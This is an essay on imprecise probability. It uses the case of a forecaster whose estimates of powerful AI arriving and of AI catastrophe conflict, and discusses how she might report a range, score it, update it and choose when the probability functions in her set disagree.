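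| Outcome | Her judgments | Lower P(D) | Raise P(D given A) | Raise P(A) | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1.6125 | 1.7000 | 1.4625 | 1.4250 | 1.6104 |
| A without D | 0.3125 | 0.3000 | 0.3625 | 0.1250 | 0.3122 |
| No A | 0.2725 | 0.2600 | 0.2725 | 0.5850 | 0.2699 |

The compromise has a lower penalty than her incoherent judgments in every row, though never by more than 0.003. Each of the three repairs has a higher penalty than her original judgments in one of the outcomes. So if she wants to be coherent because it guarantees an improvement, she has a reason to include mixtures in her set as well as the repairs.

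The forecaster also needn't adopt the compromise just because it is sure to be an improvement. Konek quotes James Joyce, who says that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok in every season, but that he isn't recommending Churchill by saying so. Joshua should move to 0.2 and 0.8 because he knows the coin, but the forecaster has no such knowledge about AI. She can keep using her three judgments while she thinks. But she can't defend all three to a reader who has multiplied two of them together, which is enough to support premise 1.

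### When the reasons seem balanced

Premise 2 looks doubtful because the reasons for trusting different judgments are rarely so evenly matched. She may have read far more about AI timelines than about AI danger, and she could use Nau's confidence weights to take account of that difference. But a good reason to trust one judgment can rule out a repair without narrowing her range for P(D).

| She becomes sure that | Repairs left | P(D) |
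|---|---|---|
| P(A) = 0.5 is right | Lower P(D) or raise P(D given A) | 0.10 or 0.15 |
| P(D given A) = 0.2 is right | Lower P(D) or raise P(A) | 0.10 or 0.15 |
| P(D) = 0.15 is right | Raise P(A) or raise P(D given A) | 0.15 |

Years of work on timelines would let her rule out a 75% chance of powerful AI but would not change her range for p(doom). To narrow that range, she needs a reason to prefer either her direct estimate of catastrophe or the one she gets by multiplying probabilities. Carlsmith thought both kinds of estimate were open to bias, so such a reason may be hard to find.

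Premise 2 also doesn't require an exact tie. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. Someone who is indifferent has concluded that the options are equally good, so a small improvement to one settles the choice. The same improvement may leave an undecided person, who has reached no such conclusion, as undecided as before.

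The same test works for repairs. Suppose the forecaster finds that she spent ten minutes longer on P(A) than on P(D). If her reasons were exactly balanced, the extra time should tip her towards keeping P(A). It probably won't, because ten minutes matters little given her uncertainty about how the two estimates go wrong. Premise 2 requires only that none of her reasons is strong enough to settle which repair to choose. That may change after she has read more or estimated everything again, and then she should publish a smaller set.

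### Picking a repair

Perhaps the forecaster may simply choose one of the three repairs. William James argued that people are free to believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence, and all three repairs are consistent with hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this attitude epistemic voluntarism and finds something close to it in Ramsey and de Finetti. But Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a betting argument to conclude that perfectly rational people always have sharp probabilities.

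Kaplan answers people who demand a single number by saying that giving one amounts to "false precision". If you say 0.8 only because somebody made you name a figure, you have no reason for 0.8. This is a good answer to a demand, but James only permits the forecaster to pick a repair. Since that permission also lets her decline to pick one, Kaplan's argument shows against James only that she may report the set, not that she must.

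The argument that a forecaster *should* report a set is stronger when she publishes, because an arbitrary choice of how to make her estimates coherent does little harm in private but misleads readers. If three forecasters share the same three judgments and the same evidence, but each resolves the conflict differently, readers will see one p(doom) of 10% and two of 15%. One forecaster will also appear to think powerful AI much more likely than the others do. Readers may look for the evidence behind this disagreement, but there isn't any.

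### Averaging the repairs

Averaging the repairs seems less arbitrary than picking one, but the result depends on how she weights them. An equal mixture of the three puts P(D) at about 0.133. The value 0.15 counts twice in that mixture only because two of the repairs leave P(D) unchanged. If she weights the two distinct values equally instead, she gets 0.125. She also has to choose among several averaging rules.

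Part of the discussion of Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* was mainly about which average to use. The paper's headline figure of about 1.6% was the geometric mean of a distribution of risk estimates. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) A commenter replied that someone who wanted a fair betting price should use the ordinary arithmetic mean, which for the same distribution was 9.65%, about six times as high.

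The commenter's example was a fair coin that decides which of two other coins you toss. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The probability of heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two. The geometric mean is about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, so the results don't add up to 100%.

Bates had averaged odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Averaging them geometrically gives the right answer of 50% for the two coins, but it fails when the possibilities are less symmetrical. If your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, your overall chance is the arithmetic mean, 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. Suppose you can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. With a 25% chance of winning, pressing it gains you $5 on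 average, but with a 9% chance it loses you about $11.

The commenter accepted geometric means for pooling different people's forecasts, but insisted on the arithmetic mean when one person acts on her own uncertainty. Bates thought neither average was a good substitute for the full distribution, and compared acting on an average to buying trousers with 1.97 legs. I think the commenter is right about the bets once someone has real weights for the possibilities. But the forecaster has no such weights, and the dispute shows how much an average can depend on choices that aren't determined by her judgments.

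In her case the two rules give almost the same P(D), 0.133 and 0.131, because the repairs are close together. But if she applies geometric averaging to the odds of each of the three states, she gets about 0.131 for catastrophe, 0.449 for powerful AI without catastrophe and 0.409 for no powerful AI. These add up to 0.989, so her probabilities are incoherent again.

Arithmetic averaging keeps her coherent but can lose a judgment of independence that every repair shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two probability functions that both treat events X and Y as independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. In their average, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability that both happen is 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence requires. Anyone who adopted the average would therefore treat X as evidence for Y, although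 neither function does. This also counts against putting every mixture in the set, which the search for a sure improvement gave a reason to do.

### DiGiovanni's case against best guesses

In a 2025 essay, Anthony DiGiovanni criticised the idea behind both picking and averaging, that a person should always go with her best guess. Someone may weigh every consideration she can think of and find both 0.2 and 0.3 reasonable. She could write down 0.25, but her evidence doesn't single out that number. DiGiovanni denies that rationality requires her to produce such a number when she has no best guess.

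On this view, almost every belief about the real world should be imprecise, not only beliefs about the far future. People get by with single numbers because everyday decisions usually come out the same wherever in the range the probability lies, but decisions about the far future may change depending on where it lies.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton tries to persuade the reader of most of the case for imprecision with a simple example. Nobody says that the chance of rain is 0.50496847. Clifton argues that if you agree beliefs that precise would be unreasonable, you no longer have any objection in principle to imprecision, and the only remaining question is how much a given case calls for.

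Clifton's conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A person can find it absurd to state her credence to eight decimal places because she can't measure it that finely, and still believe she has an exact credence. Even if Clifton is right, slight imprecision about rain doesn't show that a range from 0.10 to 0.15 is appropriate, let alone one from 0 to 0.5.

One critic complained that DiGiovanni asserts his key premise without arguing for it, and another that he doesn't explain where the range comes from. The second complaint applies equally to single numbers, since nobody has a good account of where a p(doom) of 0.2 comes from either. A range can at least start from comparisons. If a forecaster is confident only that catastrophe is more likely than flipping four heads in a row and less likely than rolling a six, every probability between 0.0625 and about 0.167 is consistent with her view.

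A philosopher could also accept that the evidence picks out no single number but deny that she should respond with a range. Perhaps the evidence leaves it unsettled which precise credence she ought to have. She would then be uncertain about what to believe, and could have a precise credence without breaking any definite rule. This reply allows her to use a single number but doesn't help her choose one, so it doesn't affect premise 2.

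When applied to the contradictory forecaster, DiGiovanni's argument may prove too much. She had three best guesses, and if his argument works against a precise P(D), it works equally against her 0.5 and her 0.2, so she should have given ranges from the start. Suppose she had put P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6, P(D given A) between 0.15 and 0.25, and P(D) between 0.10 and 0.20. The products of the first two run from 0.06 to 0.15, so all three ranges are consistent whenever P(D) is between 0.10 and 0.15. She would have reached the same range with no contradiction to repair, although the match depends on the widths chosen for this example. She should therefore ask whether she ever meant her numbers exactly before she collects repairs.

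### What she commits herself to by reporting the set

Premise 4 is the weakest. What she reports depends on what she means by "compatible". Even the method that keeps whole judgments relies on an assumption about her mistakes, because reporting only the repairs that keep two of her three judgments implies that at most one is wrong.

| She assumes that | P(D) |
|---|---|
| At most one judgment is wrong | 0.10 or 0.15 |
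| At most two are wrong | 0 to 0.5 |
| All three may be wrong | 0 to 1 |

The 0.5 in the middle row comes from keeping only P(A).

When she reports 0.10 and 0.15, she still claims more than she knows, because she doesn't know that two of her judgments are right. But she claims less than if she adopted one repair, since accepting any one repair commits her to accepting that one of the three repairs is correct. So a comparative version of premise 4 still holds. If claiming less were all that mattered, though, she should report the whole range from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. She needs a positive reason to stop at the narrower set. The obvious one is that she made each judgment with some care, and the contradiction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The strength of that reason depends on how careful she was.

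Another objection is that the end points of the set are as hard to justify as a single probability. Someone who rejects 0.15 because she can't say why it isn't 0.16 has just as much trouble defending a range that ends at exactly 0.15. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares beliefs to clouds, which have no exact edges. Philosophers often reject precise credences for that reason but then propose intervals with exact edges.

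Lyon illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 balls. If exactly 30 are black and the rest are red or blue, the probability of drawing a blue ball can be anything from 0 to 0.7. If somebody tells you only that *about* 30 are black, no exact number is the right upper limit. Lyon argues that most evidence is vague in this way, because so much of it comes from people speaking loosely.

David Christensen, whom Lyon quotes, defends probability intervals as approximations. He compares them to describing the position of Lake Champlain, which has no exact northern or southern tip but is much better described by two latitudes than by one. Patrick Maher answered that some beliefs are far less definite than the shore of a lake, such as a person's credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy. Credence in an AI catastrophe is probably more like the Andromeda example than the lake.

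Lyon himself suggests letting probability functions belong to the set by degrees. For his credence in rain, he draws a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8 and fades towards 0 and 1, so there is no sharp boundary where nearly equal values get very different treatment. He admits that the curve is more exact than anything in his head. A person unsure of her set could also report a set of sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses where such refinements should end. Its answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires, just as you need the Moon's gravity to predict the tides but not the path of a cannonball.

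The forecaster has a partial answer that isn't available in Christensen's and Lyon's cases, because she never had to decide where her range should stop. Its end points are her own 0.15 and the product of her own 0.5 and 0.2, so they are as arbitrary as the numbers she started with. If she had rounded each of those numbers to the nearest 0.05, the unrounded values could put P(D) anywhere from about 0.083 (0.475 × 0.175) to 0.175, so reporting "roughly 8% to 18%" would be more honest than "10% to 15%".

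### Thin evidence and conflicting judgments

The usual defence of ranges is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin you know nothing about. You might give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but you have much evidence for it only in the first. With ranges, you can show this difference by giving 0.5 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the second. Scott Sturgeon states the general principle that fuzzy evidence calls for a fuzzy attitude. Lyon also assumes this principle, but says he knows of no arguments for or against it.

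This defence doesn't apply to the forecaster's set. Suppose her evidence about AI is extremely thin and she guesses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.10. Because 0.5 times 0.2 is 0.10, her guesses happen to be coherent, and she reports exactly 0.10. An expert with excellent evidence who says 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15 reports a range. The width of the range depends on how far the third number is from the product of the first two, which it can match by luck.

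Even when evidence conflicts, the width of a range is a poor measure of how much someone knows, though Walley tentatively suggested using it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says a coin favours heads and the other tails. After hearing both, you have more evidence, but your range may be wide.

Levi offers her a better defence. He argued that one person can be in conflict the way a committee can, and that a set of probabilities represents the conflict more faithfully than a compromise that no member supports. This fits a forecaster whose judgments have separate sources. Her P(A) might come from trends in computing, her P(D given A) from technical arguments about controlling AI, and her P(D) from how often predicted catastrophes have happened. Each estimate has some support, and she is undecided about how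 to reconcile them.

The argument for reporting a set doesn't apply to someone who made an arithmetic mistake. If she wrote 0.15 because she thought that half of 0.2 was 0.15, she has no conflicting judgments for a set to represent, and she should correct the mistake. The argument is strongest when she would still defend each of the three judgments on its own after seeing that they are inconsistent.

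### Can anyone score a range?

Forecasters improve partly because other people check their predictions, so it matters whether anyone can score a range. The Brier score works well for single probabilities because a forecaster can minimize her expected penalty only by reporting the probability she believes. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

The natural way to extend scoring to ranges fails. Seidenfeld and colleagues first try penalising whichever end of the range is closer to the truth, which is the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. A forecaster can then avoid any penalty by always reporting 0 to 1, so they add the width of the range to the penalty. But a report of 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a penalty of 9/16 whether or not the event happens, while a single probability of 0.5 gets only 1/4, which rewards the forecaster for hiding her uncertainty.

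They prove that for any continuous score that gives each forecast a single number, there is some range a forecaster could hold for which a different report does at least as well whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who holds that range then has no reason to prefer reporting it.

They give each end of the range its own penalty and never add the two. If the forecaster reports x as her lower probability for D, her penalty is (1 − x)² if D happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. Suppose her true range is 0.10 to 0.15 and she judges each report by its worst expected penalty over that range. For the lower end, the worst case is P(D) = 0.10, where the expected penalty is 1 − 0.2x + x². This is smallest at x = 0.10, so she does best by reporting her true lower probability. A mirror-image penalty for the upper end leads her to report 0.15.

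Adding the two penalties together removes the forecaster's incentive to report her true range. Her worst expected total penalty is 1.2575 if she reports that range and 1.255 if she gives 0.15 as both ends, so she would do best to report only the most pessimistic number. To avoid this, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare forecasts on one penalty first and use the other only to break ties. That gives her the right incentive, but a tournament scored this way would be odd, because the smallest advantage at one end of the range would outweigh any advantage at the other.

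Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that a forecaster with a range can't choose between reports because the probability functions in her set disagree about which report is best. The decision maker who will use the forecast has to tell her how to settle such disagreements. But if the decision maker announces a fixed rule, such as giving both ends of the range equal weight, the forecaster can report only the one probability that the rule would produce.

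So the decision maker announces only how likely each set of weights is, and draws the weights after seeing the report. He acts on the resulting average and pays the forecaster a share of what he earns. Suppose he draws weights of 0.3 on 0.10 and 0.7 on 0.15. If she reported her true range, he acts on 0.135, the best choice for someone with her beliefs and those weights. If she reported just 0.125, he acts on 0.125 for every draw, which is right only when the weights are equal. Over all the draws, reporting the true range earns her more.

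The scheme has two problems for a forecaster of AI catastrophe. She must value her own prospects using whatever weights the decision maker draws, even though she reported a range because she had no weights. Also, the payments can distinguish between reports only if the reports lead to different actions. A government deciding only whether to fund a safety programme might act identically on 0.10 and 0.12, and would then have no way to reward her for telling them apart. Neither scheme helps if D is human extinction and it happens, so people could test her ranges only on nearer, less severe events.

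Scoring also can't settle whether her set includes mixtures. Singh and colleagues treat two sets as the same belief if they have the same mixtures. By that standard, a forecaster who thinks P(D) is either 0.10 or 0.15 believes the same thing as one who also allows every value in between.

### Reporting a set without believing it

Singh and colleagues call a report truthful if it matches the set that the forecaster believes. The forecaster with conflicting estimates has no such set when she starts. She believes, or at least says, three things that can't all be true, and she may never have considered a 75% chance of powerful AI until the arithmetic produced it. She would therefore misdescribe her beliefs if she published the set as what she had believed all along.

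The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a person's beliefs from her access to them and from the process of getting her to state them, and imprecision can come from any of the three. The forecaster may have a precise credence in D but introspect it badly. Her two values are then like readings from an unreliable thermometer, and taking more readings may help. Or, on Levi's view, the range may be her considered opinion.

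The four premises concern what she may claim, so they support a report that works on either interpretation: "My judgments conflict, and these are the ways to reconcile them." They don't show that she should believe the set in Levi's sense. That would be a larger change, because the set would then also govern how she learns from new evidence and how she acts. She could publish the range and still plan her own life around 0.10, provided she doesn't claim that her evidence required that choice.

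A forecaster could publish a best guess alongside the set. Lyon recommends asking people for both a best guess and an interval, because the guess indicates where a vague credence is centred and the interval indicates how far it spreads. He presents evidence that combining the two makes a group's pooled estimates more accurate. A forecaster should state a best guess if she has a real leaning, but leave it blank if she would have to invent one.

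Whatever she believes, she shouldn't publish the range on its own. A reader who sees only "10% to 15%" will probably take it for a careful estimate with a small margin of error. If she also publishes her three judgments, a reader who knows more than she does about one of them can resolve the conflict between them, which she couldn't do.

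## What new evidence does to the set

After the forecaster publishes her judgments and her range, the range has to change as she learns more. Someone with a single probability function updates by conditioning, which means that when she learns E is true, her new probability for any claim is her old probability for that claim given E. The standard rule for a set is to condition each function separately and keep all the results, dropping only the functions that gave E a probability of 0, because they have no probabilities given E.

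### When powerful AI arrives

Suppose A comes true. Each repair changed a different one of her three judgments, and the rule updates them as follows:

| Repair | P(A) before | P(D) before | P(D) after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower P(D) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Raise P(D given A) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Raise P(A) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Her range for catastrophe was 0.10 to 0.15 and is now 0.20 to 0.30. It is twice as wide, but the top is still one and a half times the bottom. The first two repairs gave A a probability of 0.5, so the news doubles their estimates of D. The third repair's estimate was at the top of the old range and is at the bottom of the new one, because that repair reached 0.15 by making powerful AI more likely to arrive, not more dangerous.

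The arrival of powerful AI doesn't resolve her contradiction either. She now has two probabilities for D, the 0.2 she stated for P(D given A) and the 0.3 that her other two judgments imply. If the date had passed without powerful AI, all three repairs would have given D a probability of 0.

This calculation assumes that she learns only A. In practice she would also learn when powerful AI arrived and that it had not yet caused a catastrophe. An arrival one month before the date leaves much less time for D than an arrival ten years before it, and her three functions don't cover timing.

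The third repair gave A a probability of 0.75 and the others gave it only 0.5, but the rule does not favor the third for its better prediction, because the forecaster has no weights on the repairs to adjust. Someone who had started with equal weights of 1/3 would now give the third 3/7 and each of the others 2/7, which makes P(D) about 0.229.

### Discarding functions that predicted badly

Some economists think members that predict badly should be dropped from the set. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines an investor who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay flat or shrink. Unemployment then rises, which rules out growth. The experts had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. The standard rule keeps all three forecasts. Maximum likelihood updating, which *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler,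 keeps only the third, although the second gave no growth almost as high a probability.

Under Kovach's compromise, Kate picks a threshold between 0 and 1 and keeps each function that gave the evidence at least that fraction of the highest probability any function gave it. With a threshold of one half, she drops only the first expert. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shrinks the whole set towards the best predictors before conditioning, instead of cutting part of it off.

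Applied to the forecaster's three repairs and all their mixtures, the rules give these ranges after A comes true:

| Rule | P(D) after A |
|---|---|
| Keep every function | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Keep functions at least 80% as good as the best | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Shrink the set halfway towards the best | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Keep only the best | 0.20 |

The apparent progress in the last row rests on very little evidence. The third repair gave A a probability only one and a half times as high as the others did. A coin that lands heads once is even stronger evidence, favouring "this coin has two heads" over "this coin is fair" by two to one, and nobody would rule out a fair coin on that basis. The forecaster also never predicted A with a probability of 0.75. She got that number only by solving for P(A).

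Discarding also makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives. One of Kovach's examples has four possible states, and the evidence rules out the fourth and then the third. Someone who keeps only the best predictors at each step gives the first state a final probability of 2/3, while someone who learns both facts at once gives it 1/2.

More seriously, discarding functions can bring back the sure losses that coherence was meant to prevent. Suppose another forecaster has two functions, and both give catastrophe a probability of 0.26. The first gives a probability of 0.9 that governments will sign an AI treaty, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 with a treaty and 0.8 without one. The second assumes that governments sign only when the situation is already desperate. It gives a treaty a probability of 0.1, and puts the risk at 0.8 with a treaty and 0.2 without one.

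The first function will have predicted better if governments sign, and the second if they don't. In either case, the better predictor will then give catastrophe a probability of 0.2, so a forecaster who keeps only that function will end up at 0.2. Today she would pay $0.26 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and later she would sell it for $0.20, so she is certain to lose six cents.

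*Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* defends discarding and recommends a small change to the standard rule. The change lets people learn in cases where the standard rule doesn't, but the paper accepts that it provides only a weaker kind of coherence. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable. It finds problems with the coherence of a threshold rule called Alpha Cut, with how the rule represents missing information, and with how well its users choose bets.

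They test performance by simulating a coin of unknown bias, which is tossed four more times before each of 1,000 bets. An agent with a single probability function, who starts by treating every bias as equally likely, has done at least as well as every rival examined so far. But the simulation favors agents who learn quickly from repeated tosses, so it is a weak guide to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

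### Dilation

The forecaster in the treaty example could avoid her sure loss by keeping both probability functions. But then her probability of catastrophe would widen from exactly 0.26 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8 whether or not governments sign. This is called dilation, which happens when every possible result of an observation leads to a wider range that contains the old one.

The best-known example comes from Roger White. You know nothing about a claim X, so your range for its probability is 0 to 1. White knows whether X is true. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

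Before you looked, heads had a probability of exactly 0.5. Now you know the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so each function's probability for heads must equal its probability for X.

| P(X) | Heads, if "X" lands up | Heads, if "not X" lands up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Your range for heads is now 0 to 1, and it would have been 0 to 1 if "not X" had landed up.

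White finds this absurd. You know nothing about X, so seeing "X" on top seems to tell you nothing about whether the coin landed heads. He also argues from van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your credence now to match what you expect it to be later. You know before the toss that your range for heads is about to become 0 to 1, so the principle implies that it should be 0 to 1 already, even though the coin is fair. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

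The main reply is that the observation is relevant on every row of the table except the one where P(X) is 0.5. Anyone confident of X should take an "X" on top as strong evidence for heads, and anyone confident that X is false should take it as strong evidence for tails. You don't know which of these people to agree with, so you don't know what the observation is evidence for. The widening reflects an unknown dependence between the coin and X, which already existed but did not affect the probability of heads until you looked.

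The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also answers the argument from Reflection. Your range for heads is the same after either result, but your set of probability functions is different. A function that gives heads 0.9 after "X" lands up gives it 0.1 after "not X". Each function separately satisfies the principle, and only the range seems to break it. Hart and Titelbaum, whom the encyclopedia cites, suspect that people's intuitions are wrong, because conditioning on "heads if and only if X" is confusing even with precise probabilities.

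The reply about unknown dependence seems right, and it is easier to accept for the treaty than for the coin. A forecaster who hasn't decided whether a treaty would be reassuring or alarming doesn't know what to conclude when governments sign one. She could prevent the dilation by deciding. It is still uncomfortable that she can foresee the loss of precision and may prefer not to look. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this preference conflicts with a familiar result that free information is worth having.

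The original forecaster's three repairs don't dilate when she learns whether powerful AI arrives (A), because her range for D widens if it does and shrinks to 0 if it doesn't.

### Inertia

Under the standard rule, a range from 0 to 1 may never get narrower. Suppose the forecaster had kept only P(A) = 0.5. Once powerful AI arrives, her range for D is 0 to 1. She then sees a warning sign that has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. This multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten under every function in her set, but the range is still 0 to 1.

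| P(D) before the warning | P(D) after it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 |

The evidence has changed almost every function in the set substantially, but the range is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that the standard updating rule has the same problem because it cannot update without prior information, however strong the data.

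Removing the two extreme functions doesn't help. Any probability above 0 that she might hold after the warning can result from a smaller starting probability above 0, so a range that includes everything strictly between 0 and 1 stays the same.

Her three repairs don't have this problem. The same warning would move their range from 0.20–0.30 to 0.71–0.81. The sets at risk are those with missing judgments. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's premises but dropped one of the 40% estimates had a range of 0 to 12.8% for the probability that all six are true, and no warning will raise the lower end above 0.

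Even the repairs are safe only if she has judged how the evidence bears on catastrophe. Suppose she sees the warning but has never considered how likely it would be with or without a catastrophe. The completions then include some functions on which such a warning appears only if a catastrophe is coming, and others on which it never appears if one is coming. Her range for D widens from 0.20–0.30 to 0–1 and stays there until she makes some judgment about what warnings mean. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* raises a general form of this problem as an objection to the view that a person's set should contain every function compatible with her evidence.

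Walley accepted inertia for a range from 0 to 1, since someone who starts with no opinion has no prior judgment for the evidence to revise. He recommended starting with a slightly narrower range instead, but the result can depend heavily on the endpoints chosen. If the forecaster starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and sees three independent warnings of the same strength, the lower end rises to 0.91. If she starts at 0.001 to 0.999, the same warnings raise it only to 0.50. Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley and denies that a range from 0 to 1 is ever a legitimate state of belief. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences doesn't suffer from inertia.

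Discarding functions that predicted badly also ends inertia, but it can make the forecaster too confident. With a threshold of one half, a single warning moves her range from 0–1 to 0.89–1. With a threshold of one fifth, the lower end is 0.56. She began with no opinion about the danger, so most of that confidence comes from the threshold.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can also make a person's beliefs depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after she got her evidence. Two forecasters who know all the same things could then disagree only because one of them thought of a scenario earlier. This is a worry for forecasts of AI catastrophe because people keep thinking of new ways for things to go wrong.

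### Evidence that could separate the repairs

Evidence can move the forecaster's range a long way without showing which repair is right. The warning sign raised every estimate of D, but its probability was 0.185 under the repair with P(D given A) = 0.3 and 0.14 under the two with 0.2, a ratio of only about 1.3. News about the pace of AI research could rule out the third repair, but that wouldn't narrow her range for P(D).

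The most direct evidence about P(D given A) is whether D happens after A, but it comes too late to help the forecaster. If there is a catastrophe, she may not be alive to update. If the date passes without one, every function in the set gives D a probability of 0, so her range is no longer needed.

It would also be weak evidence. After A, a catastrophe is 1.5 times as likely if its probability is 0.3 as if it is 0.2, and the absence of a catastrophe is 1.14 times as likely if the probability is 0.2 as if it is 0.3. Even if powerful AI could arrive repeatedly, with independent outcomes, it would typically take more than a hundred arrivals for the record to favour the correct probability by 20 to 1. Bayesians often reassure critics that different starting points "wash out" as evidence accumulates. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen discuss the complaint that the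 short run often matters more. That complaint applies to AI catastrophe, because there will be no long series of arrivals to learn from.

She could get better evidence by testing herself on other questions. For example, she could estimate the probability that a company releases a product by June, the probability of a serious security breach by June if the company does release it, and, separately, the probability that both happen. After a few hundred such questions, she could check whether her direct estimates of both happening were more accurate than the ones she got by multiplying the first two probabilities.

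A clear result would narrow her range more than any warning sign would. It would give her a reason to lower P(D) to 0.10 if the multiplied estimates proved more accurate, or to keep it at 0.15 if the direct estimates did. She can't use the standard rule to update on this result, because her functions cover only A and D and assign no probability to her own reliability. She would have to repair her three judgments again. She would also have to assume that her estimates of AI catastrophe are skewed in the same way as her estimates of security breaches, which resolved questions about products can't confirm, however many there are.

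## Rules for choosing when the probability functions disagree

A few hundred test questions would take years, and the forecaster has to make decisions in the meantime. The standard rule for a single probability function is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a set of functions, each option has an expected value under each function, and the option with the highest expected value may differ from one function to another.

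Sometimes the same choice is best under every probability function in the set. Suppose the forecaster, whose range for D is 0.10 to 0.15, can buy a ticket that pays 1 if D happens. (Payoffs here measure how good an outcome is for her, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could spend money after a catastrophe.) At a price of 0.08, buying is better under every function in her set, and at 0.20 refusing is. She can act in both cases without deciding which of her judgments is wrong. Even if her range were much wider, say 0 to 0.5, she would still know to refuse the ticket at 0.60.

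At a price of 0.12, her functions disagree, and she needs a further rule.

### Four rules and three options

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gives formal definitions of the first three of these rules. Hurwicz's criterion is another standard one.

- **E-admissibility** (Levi): she may choose any option that at least one function in the set ranks first.
- **Maximality** (Walley): she rejects an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value on every function.
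- **Gamma-maximin**: she finds the lowest expected value of each option across the set, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.
- **Hurwicz's criterion**: she takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values, and chooses the option with the highest average.

If every function ranks the same option first, all four rules select it. An example shows where the rules differ. A forecaster has a range of 0.05 to 0.6 for P(D) and must choose one of three options.

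| Option | Payoff | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe ticket | 1 if D | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Safety ticket | 1 if not D | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| Fixed payment | 0.45 for certain | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The fixed payment doesn't have the highest expected value under any of the functions. Under every function, either D or its absence has a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the tickets is worth more than 0.45. E-admissibility therefore permits the two tickets and rules out the fixed payment.

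Maximality permits all three options, because neither ticket beats the fixed payment on every function. The safety ticket beats it only if P(D) is below 0.55, and the catastrophe ticket only if P(D) is above 0.45. Gamma-maximin selects the fixed payment, because its lowest value, 0.45, is higher than either ticket's. Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights selects the safety ticket, and still does until the weight on the lowest value exceeds about 0.91.

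The case for the fixed payment weakens if she can toss a coin to decide which ticket to take, because this plan is worth exactly 0.5 on every function. Maximality then rejects the fixed payment, and Gamma-maximin selects the coin toss. But if the coin picks the catastrophe ticket and she can still exchange it for the fixed payment, Gamma-maximin favours the exchange, because the ticket's lowest value is 0.05. She would also exchange the safety ticket, whose lowest value is 0.40, so she can benefit from the coin only if she sticks to its result.

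E-admissibility also has an odd result. It permits the fixed payment when either ticket is the only alternative, and rules it out only when both tickets are available. Someone who prefers maximality can object that she should reject an option only if she can point to a single better one. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that, with both tickets available, the fixed payment is a mistake whatever the right probability of D is.

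E-admissibility is also the only one of the four rules whose result can depend on whether the set includes mixtures. If the fixed payment is raised to 0.55, functions that put P(D) between 0.45 and 0.55 rank it first, so the rule permits it when the set includes them. If the set contains only the two functions at the ends of the range, one ranks the safety ticket first and the other the catastrophe ticket, so the rule excludes the fixed payment. Filling in the values between the forecaster's repairs therefore can change which options she may choose, even though it doesn't change the end points of her range.

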